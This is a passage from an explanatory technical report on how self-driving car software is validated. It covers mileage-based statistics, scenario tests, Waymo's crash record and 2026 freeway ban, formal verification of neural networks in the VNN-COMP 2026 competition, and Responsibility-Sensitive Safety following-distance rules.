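Test driving seems to avoid many of these judgements, because anyone can count crashes. The difficulty is that serious crashes are rare.

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a rate of p or worse needs n to be so large that a car with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

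(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. This means a car with a rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of having a rate below p.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, though it would not show that the cars are worse than human drivers.

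Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less severe events and for more ambitious claims, using human drivers' event rates per 100 million miles as benchmarks.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
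| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row also requires that, if the cars really are 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of showing it. Without that condition, the distance for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. A large fleet can reach the distances for injuries and crashes, so developers can learn about these much sooner than about deaths. But low rates of minor crashes are only indirect evidence about fatal ones, which may have different causes.

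*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from SAE, objects that the estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion, since about 99 deaths would occur over that distance. But the objection holds for large improvements. For cars 80% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the bottom row gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be correct because 275 million are needed even with no deaths.

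The calculation also assumes that the system and the mix of roads stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the SystemSafety mailing list, one contributor describes this as the best possible case, which is useful mainly for exposing claims that rest on too little evidence. If developers retrain the network, the count starts again unless they can show that the old evidence carries over, so a 12.5-year test would never finish if the software changed every month.

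The same contributor thinks Kalra and Paddock ask the wrong question, because they treat the car as if people knew nothing about it except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without other evidence, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that evidence. Suppose earlier work justifies a 90% probability that the car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human one, and a 10% probability that the two are equal. About 76 million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 95%. This is much more manageable than 275 million miles, but the reduction depends entirely on the initial 90%, which people have to reach by judging the design, the data and the tests.

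### Scenario tests and simulation

Most miles are uneventful, so much of a long road test is spent waiting. Scenario testing goes straight to the situations in which the car might fail. The overall failure rate is a sum over scenarios:

failures per mile = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Here f is how often a car meets a scenario per mile, and q is the probability that it fails when it does. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 runs of this scenario without a failure show with 95% confidence that q is below one in a thousand. Multiplying this bound by f gives less than one such failure per 100 million miles. On ordinary roads, a car would have to drive 300 million miles to meet 3,000 such pedestrians. Testers could complete the runs much sooner with a dummy on a closed track, and sooner still in a simulator.

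The saving depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out and on the 3,000 runs being a fair sample of how they do it. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true limit on the failure rate is ten times higher. SMIRK's 25 systematically chosen scenarios are good for finding faults, but they are not a random sample, so a clean result would not support any estimate of the failure rate. Testers can run difficult cases more often than they occur, as long as they give each one less weight in the calculation.

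Testing in a simulator also assumes that software that would fail on the road will fail in the simulation. Developers can check this by recreating recorded encounters and comparing the car's responses, but only for the kinds of encounter they have recorded. Hawkins's artificial rain has the same weakness, because a detector that copes well with generated raindrops may cope badly with real ones.

Completeness is harder to check. Suppose the testers have overlooked a situation that occurs once in a million miles and in which the car fails one time in ten. That alone causes ten failures per 100 million miles, ten times the limit in the pedestrian example, and no number of successful runs in the listed scenarios would reveal it. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road driving with simulation and scenario tests, and running limited pilot schemes, but they expect some uncertainty to remain.

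### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven further than Kalra and Paddock thought a test fleet could. When they wrote, it was still a Google project with 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the driverless total as 271 million miles, and Fortune's November 2026 report dates the figures to the end of June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes.

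These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars about 185. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is the benchmark. Waymo's cars had about 68 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and Waymo assumes a rate of about 378 for human drivers. The national figure in Kalra and Paddock is only 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, but it would be an unfair benchmark because it counts injured people rather than crashes and includes long stretches of rural road and motorway, where cars meet fewer hazards per mile than in cities. Still, the size of the improvement depends on which human drivers Waymo chooses for the comparison. Loupia also calls the results promising but dependent on the method.

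The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by American insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), so results from the first two cities would have overstated the advantage in the third.

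The total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million that a death-free record requires. It does not settle the question of deaths, because the calculation applies to a system that stays the same, and Waymo changed its system over those miles.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing repeated incursions into places where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had driven on them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar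 Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo told Fortune that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not appear in its injury statistics, however dangerous it is to drive among road workers. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, counts negligent driving among the risks that an overall failure rate leaves out. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unfit for freeways with construction work.

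This had happened before, which is more troubling for human validation. Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective actions followed, including a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles. Someone must have judged those measures sufficient, but they were not. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem effectively. People must again decide how much evidence is enough, but the 3/p rule indicates the scale. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in a thousand of the closures it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative closures without an entry.

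### Mistakes by the people who check

People who check a system make mistakes, and some of these make the system look better than it is. The most basic are labelling errors. Hawkins warns that people label unclear images inconsistently, and that errors become more likely as the team grows and its members develop different habits. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stop signs, and the labellers overlook 30 that are mostly hidden by leaves. The detector misses those 30 and 40 others, so it finds 930 signs, or 93%. But only the 970 labelled signs count in the test, so its score is 95.9%. The detector passes a 95% requirement that it should fail, because it and the labellers missed the same 30 signs.

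Hawkins's team trains its labellers, particularly on partly hidden signs, and checks a random sample of their work. By the 3/p rule, if 300 randomly chosen labels contain no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong. But a checker who looks only at existing rectangles will never find a missing one, so the sample has to consist of whole images. Having two people label the same images separately and compare their results can also reveal missing rectangles.

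When Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld independently categorised passages from the same interviews, their agreement was about 64% on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Interview passages are much harder to classify than road signs, so the figure does not apply to labelling, but it shows that two careful people using the same list of categories can still often disagree.

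Reviewers may also defer to automated results. One safety specialist in the Chalmers interviews had asked an AI tool for a complete hazard analysis and said that every sentence looked fine but the technical content could be badly wrong. Another thought that copying and pasting from old documents, which engineers already do, was more dangerous than using AI. Neither had measured how often reviewers miss such errors, so the interviews show only that practitioners take the problem seriously.

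A sensible precaution is to have reviewers write down the hazards they can identify themselves before they see the tool's list. SMIRK's reviewers worked in a similar way when they found the two missing requirements, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because there was no comparison group that worked differently. A manager can also measure a reviewer's attention by planting known errors. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 genuine ones, there were probably about 40 genuine errors, of which about ten remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

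Even honest developers tend to overestimate a network when they choose it by its score on the same test. Suppose 20 candidate networks each find 95% of signs in the long run. On a test with 1,000 signs, luck typically moves each score up or down by about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks' mistakes are independent, the best score will be about 96.3% on average. In practice, similar networks make similar mistakes, so the bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Testing the chosen network on fresh verification images removes the bias, provided that the developers don't keep reusing those images to test new candidates. Having other people create the images, as in Hawkins's example, also makes the test less likely to repeat the developers' blind spots.

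Formal independence is not always enough. One interviewee told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires, and that auditors are usually understanding about it. Another said engineers wrote hazard analyses after the software was finished, too late to affect the design. These are individual accounts, though safety engineers have little reason to exaggerate their own profession's failings. The researchers attribute the shortcuts mainly to pressure from fast software releases and too many vehicle variants. They recommend fewer variants, compliance checks during development and stronger commitment from senior managers, but they have not tested these measures.

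They also raise a longer-term concern about the reviewers. Engineers learn to recognise dangerous cases by working through difficult problems. If AI tools take over that work, a future reviewer may have read hundreds of generated hazard analyses but had little practice in finding the hazards those analyses leave out.

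## Proving a property of a neural network

A correctness proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, because a frozen network is a very long formula with no unknown parts, and mathematics can in principle settle questions about it as it does for any other formula. The theorem to prove has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output N(x) lies in the set Y

N is the function that the network computes with its current parameters. X describes the situations of interest and Y the acceptable responses, and engineers have to choose both. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample that refutes the theorem.

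### A network with two hidden units

Take a toy network that receives a car's lane offset x, its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, with positive values to the right. X is the range from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and it is among the most common fixed functions used in the layers of a network. The output y is a steering demand in degrees, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand offsets would produce only acceptable values, but it would not rule out a value above 1.5 at an offset between those tested.

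The simplest proof method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails, although the property is true. The output can never reach 2, because h₁ equals 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ equals 1 only at x = −1. The interval calculation treats the two units as if they could have different inputs.

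Splitting the range at zero solves this:

- for x from 0 to 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so y ≤ 1
- for x from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1

Every offset belongs to one of these ranges, so these two short calculations prove that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs. The property therefore holds with a margin.

The network is still a bad controller. Its output is the absolute value of x, so it demands the same steering whether the car is half a metre left or half a metre right of centre. If a positive demand turns the wheels left, a car to the right of centre returns to it, but a car to the left steers out of the lane. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses almost the same network as an illustration, except that the output always equals the input. Here that would happen if the output unit subtracted h₂ instead of adding it. The controller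 would then steer towards the centre from both sides, but y ≤ 1.5 is true with or without this change.

### Constraint solving, integer programming and linear bounds

Nobody can split a network with thousands of units by hand, so engineers use programs called verifiers. A verifier usually searches for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it rules out every such input, it has proved the theorem.

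In constraint solving, the verifier writes the search as a list of equations and inequalities. For the lane example, these are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the three equations of the network and y > 1.5. Without the ReLUs, all of them would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, would quickly find a solution or show that there is none. Each ReLU is linear in each of its two states, active (the output equals the input) and inactive (the output is zero), so two ReLUs give four combinations of states.

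| h₁ | h₂ | Possible offsets | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 |

No combination allows y > 1.5, which proves the property. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output violate the ReLU function, then correcting these violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the corrections are not enough. Earlier verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. For example, they showed that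 the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

Mixed-integer programming turns the choice between active and inactive into a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Four inequalities then describe its output h exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

With d = 1 the constraints force h = z, and with d = 0 they force h = 0. A general-purpose optimizer can then search for the largest possible y, which is 1 in the lane example. Knowing l and u precisely helps, because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no d.

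The most successful verifiers today use linear bounds. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines, the upper of which is

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the lane example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, which gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, so the property follows without splitting. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the information that both units depend on the same offset. CROWN, published in 2018, is a method of this type.

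The lower line can be h ≥ a·z with any slope a between 0 and 1. With slopes a and b for the two units, the lower bound on the output is y ≥ (a − b)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of only −1, while equal slopes give 0, which is the exact minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes in small steps to get the best bound, much as training adjusts parameters.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, calculates new bounds for both and keeps splitting any case it has not yet proved. This is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN accounts for the splits when calculating the bounds and runs this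 calculation on graphics processors.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Intervals and a single pass of linear bounds are sound but incomplete. In the lane example, intervals proved y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1.5, although that is also true. Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound are complete for ReLU networks because in the worst case they work through every combination, but they often run out of time. Straight lines never fit a curved function exactly, however often the verifier splits, so a property that holds with no margin may stay undecided.

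Unlike a timeout, a counterexample gives engineers a specific input to test. If they had asked for y ≤ 0.9, the verifier might have returned x = 1, and they could have run the network on that offset and seen the output of 1. They would then have to find the cause, such as a network that needs more training or a limit that is stricter than the car requires. With a camera network, the counterexample may be a pattern of speckles that no real camera produces, in which case X was too broad.

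### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Every verifier ran on a single rented cloud machine.

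The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without branch and bound, solved 46%. Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft networks from the Reluplex work. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

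Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, which raised its overall share from 91% to 94%. In several other sets, the people who proposed the problems had removed the easiest ones. None of these percentages is therefore the probability that a verifier will succeed on a carmaker's network.

Five sets of problems have some connection with driving, two of them from a smaller additional track. The results below are those of α,β-CROWN.

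| Network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Object detection, a simplified YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Adaptive cruise control (additional track) | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Traffic-sign detection, a small YOLO (additional track) | 39 | 11 | 28 |

The most accurate of the three sign-recognition networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but an ordinary accuracy test does not show whether slight changes to the pixels can change the answer. The property to be proved was that they never do, and no verifier could prove it for a single image. For 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found altered pixels that do change the answer, and the other nine remain open.

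The object detector did much better, though on a smaller task than SMIRK's. It is a cut-down network related to SMIRK's and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while SMIRK's images have 133 times as many pixels. The property requires only that at least one rectangle still identifies the object after the change.

The competition also included 50 problems about whether the aircraft networks are monotonic, meaning that changing an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. For a car, the equivalent would be that a closer obstacle never leads to weaker braking. All 50 problems had counterexamples, so engineers should not assume that a trained network has such a property just because it seems obvious.

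Carmakers seldom disclose the size of the networks they use, which rules out an exact comparison with the driving models of 2026. SMIRK's detector, with 7.5 million parameters, is well within the competition's range. The competition's largest network has 18 times as many, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, though some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within X. If almost none can, the network is nearly linear there, and even a huge one is easy to verify.

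A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, have only about 70,000 parameters. Their developers limited them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. The set excluded problems that a basic method could solve, so the result exaggerates the difficulty, but a transformer that drives a car is likely to be far larger.

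### Why verification stays hard

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but no known method can quickly find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network.

No known verifier is fast on every ReLU network, because these networks can encode logic puzzles. The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such unit per clause outputs 0 exactly when the values satisfy the whole list, and extra units can exclude fractions between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Whether any algorithm can do that is the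 open question of P versus NP.

This describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. The competition contains 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. A 100-variable puzzle has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems.

The number of inputs has a large effect on the worst case. A single layer of 100 ReLUs with two inputs divides the input space into at most 5,051 regions, and the network is linear in each. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 19 trillion. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time grows with the number of inputs. The hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some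 fixed c above zero.

In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI refuted that hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time is roughly

2 to the power of n · log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. For large n this exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. A competitor published its own refutation in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The argument that nothing much better than enumeration can exist has therefore lost its support, and researchers may yet find a better method. But verification is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open.

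The refutation changes nothing for anyone verifying a network today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the established practical method. That method records why each dead end failed so that the search does not repeat the mistake. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, already applies it to neural networks.

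### Robustness around one image

Many of the competition's image problems concern robustness around a single image. Suppose a network correctly recognises a stop sign in a photograph p. The property is that, for every image x in which each pixel value differs from that of p by at most ε,

the score for "stop sign" is higher than the score for any other sign

Pixel values usually have 256 levels, so ε = 1/255 of the full range lets each value move up or down by one level. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can rise, fall or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible images. A proof covers all of these images, which look the same to a person.

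The proof shows that faint noise or deliberate tampering within the limit cannot change the network's answer for this photograph. It does not establish that the network recognises stop signs. A photograph taken from a metre closer differs by far more than ε in many pixels, so the proof does not apply to it. If someone mislabelled the original image, the verifier may prove that the network gives the same wrong answer for every image within the limit.

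In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Khlaaf and Ryan consider this kind of proof weak evidence. They argue that meaningful regions around an image are difficult to define, that the regions in use are arbitrary, and that nobody can list all the images around which the answer ought to stay the same. They find it unclear what assurance, if any, the analysis provides. Their objections still hold, even though the guidance cites nothing later than 2020 and verifiers have improved greatly since then. The objections are about the choice of X, which a faster verifier does not improve.

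Such proofs are more useful when developers repeat them for many images. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The competition report gives figures for networks trained specifically to be robust, on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Allowed change per pixel value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
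|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

If the test images are a random sample, the 66.0% is an estimate of how often the network will be both right and provably robust on new images from the same source. This answers part of the York objection, because the result applies to more than a single photograph. But it is a statistic and, like any other test result, depends on how representative the images are. The table also suggests that training for robustness considerably reduces accuracy, since the network trained for larger changes gets far fewer images right.

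X can also be defined by something physical rather than by pixel values. One set of problems in the competition covers small movements of an indoor robot's camera. The regions are still minute, because the camera shifts by only around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in half a microsecond.

In the set with generated images, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats them as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. An engineer can understand a range of distances much more easily than a range of pixel values. But the theorem covers only generated images, so its relevance to real roads depends on how realistic those images are.

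Proofs are most convincing when the inputs are already physical quantities. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, including speeds and directions, so engineers can state a property for a whole region of the sky rather than only for inputs close to one example. Khlaaf and Ryan also call Reluplex promising for systems with a precise specification. A cruise controller that receives a distance and two speeds could have such a specification, but a pedestrian detector cannot, because no one can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian.

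### Who checks the proof

Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, the organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 verifiers. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 rejected answers, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs there were.

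False proofs are also harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a reported proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. Although ACT came tenth overall, it reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may contain an error. It is unclear from the scores which is true, because the problems' designers left out images with easily found counterexamples. They warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

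A program can even get full marks without proving anything. SobolBox solved all 60 problems about a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway, but it judges a property by evaluating the network at many selected points, and its developer describes the positive results as high-confidence but unsound. To catch such cases, the competition includes some networks with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only error was on a network with a hidden counterexample.

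#### Rounding

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format stores numbers of that size in steps of eight. Different processors may add the same terms in a different order, so a steering demand that is 1.4999999 in theory could come out slightly above 1.5 in the car.

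The 2026 rules deal with this by running every counterexample through one reference program. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not treat the counterexample as a refutation of other verifiers' proofs. On the 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while two other verifiers each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 make 51, at least one problem must have received both a proof and a counterexample, and under this rule no verifier lost points for it.

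A discrepancy of 0.0001 seldom matters to a cruise controller. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5, provided they know how large the rounding error can get. They also need to verify the version that runs in the car. Storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory creates a slightly different network, and a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

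#### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

A proof certificate is a record that lets a separate program confirm the result without repeating the search. For the lane example, it could consist of the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The checker confirms that neither line is below its ReLU at x = −1 or x = 1, which is enough because ReLU is convex, and adds the lines to get the upper bound of 1. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If the verifier made an error, its certificate would fail the check, so engineers would have to trust only the small checker rather than the large, heavily optimized verifier.

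The drawback is size, since a proof with a million splits needs a million small certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, confidence in a reported proof depends mostly on the verifier's reputation and on others having failed to refute the proof.

Reputation is becoming less helpful as AI makes it easier to write new verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second with 3,108 problems solved, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no incorrect answers. But its 1,947 proofs have passed only the same weak check as the other verifiers' proofs. With certificates, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI had written the verifier.

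Mathematicians already check proofs found by AI this way. A model at Anthropic discovered the core of the company's 3-SAT algorithm without human input, and the company then had the result formalised in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Engineers could prove in the same way that a certificate checker is correct. They would need to do this only once, and could then rely on the checker for every network they verify.

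Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it states the intended property. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that a Lean proof does not guarantee that the proved result is the one announced. Szeider therefore compared the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation with the claim in the paper. He found that it expressed the intended result correctly, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time. Engineers who receive a machine-checked proof about a steering network must likewise confirm that the theorem refers to the parameter file installed in the car, that the offset is in metres rather than centimetres, and that 1.5 degrees is a limit the car can safely tolerate.

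## Proving safe driving around an unproved network

An engineer can write in one line that a steering demand must not exceed 1.5 degrees, but a pedestrian detector has no such specification. A formula for detecting pedestrians would have to be true of an image in which a bus hides half of a person, and false of one in which the only person is in an advertisement on the bus. Engineers who had this formula could run it in the car and would hardly need a trained network.

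The difficulty extends beyond pedestrians. As roboticlab.eu's *Open issues of validating AI components* points out, AI is most attractive for tasks that developers cannot define well, and most major systems of an automated car, including perception and path planning, perform such tasks.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of writing an exact specification for the detector. For example, the car could be required to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement is easy to write down and doesn't refer to any trained component. They also want designers to state the assumptions about the surroundings that this requirement depends on, in a form the car can check as it drives.

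A simpler component, the runtime monitor, then enforces the property by checking a model's output during the drive and overriding unsafe commands. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, then recommended similar "safety cage" architectures in *Safely Entering the Deep*. SMIRK's anomaly detector and plausibility rules are a modest example, though no proof supports them.

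### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), one of the best-known specifications for a whole car. RSS comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and aims for a car that never causes a crash. It does not promise a car that never crashes, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent other cars from driving into it.

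RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car should swerve into the next lane, even across a line it may not normally cross, if it can do so without causing another collision.

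The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative

- d is the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
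- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_max is the strongest braking that the front car will apply

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is road the rear car can also use.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 56.25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 79 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s² instead, the rear car's braking distance falls to 80.1 metres and the safe gap falls to about 39 metres.

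Half of the distance therefore depends on one assumption about braking. If a car keeps the 39-metre gap but a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped car in front at about 64 km/h. With b_min at 4 m/s², each extra tenth of a second of response time also adds nearly five metres to the required gap, which is a concern for cars that hand part of the driving task to a remote computer. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to such cars.

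### Why the rule works

The situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. RSS then allows the rear car to accelerate by no more than a for ρ seconds, after which it must brake by at least b_min until the danger is over. If it stops, it must not set off again while the gap is too small.

The proof is an induction, in which each safe moment leads to the next. The drive starts at a safe moment, and from there one of two things happens:

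- The gap never becomes smaller than d. The cars cannot collide, because the gap would have to pass d on its way to zero.
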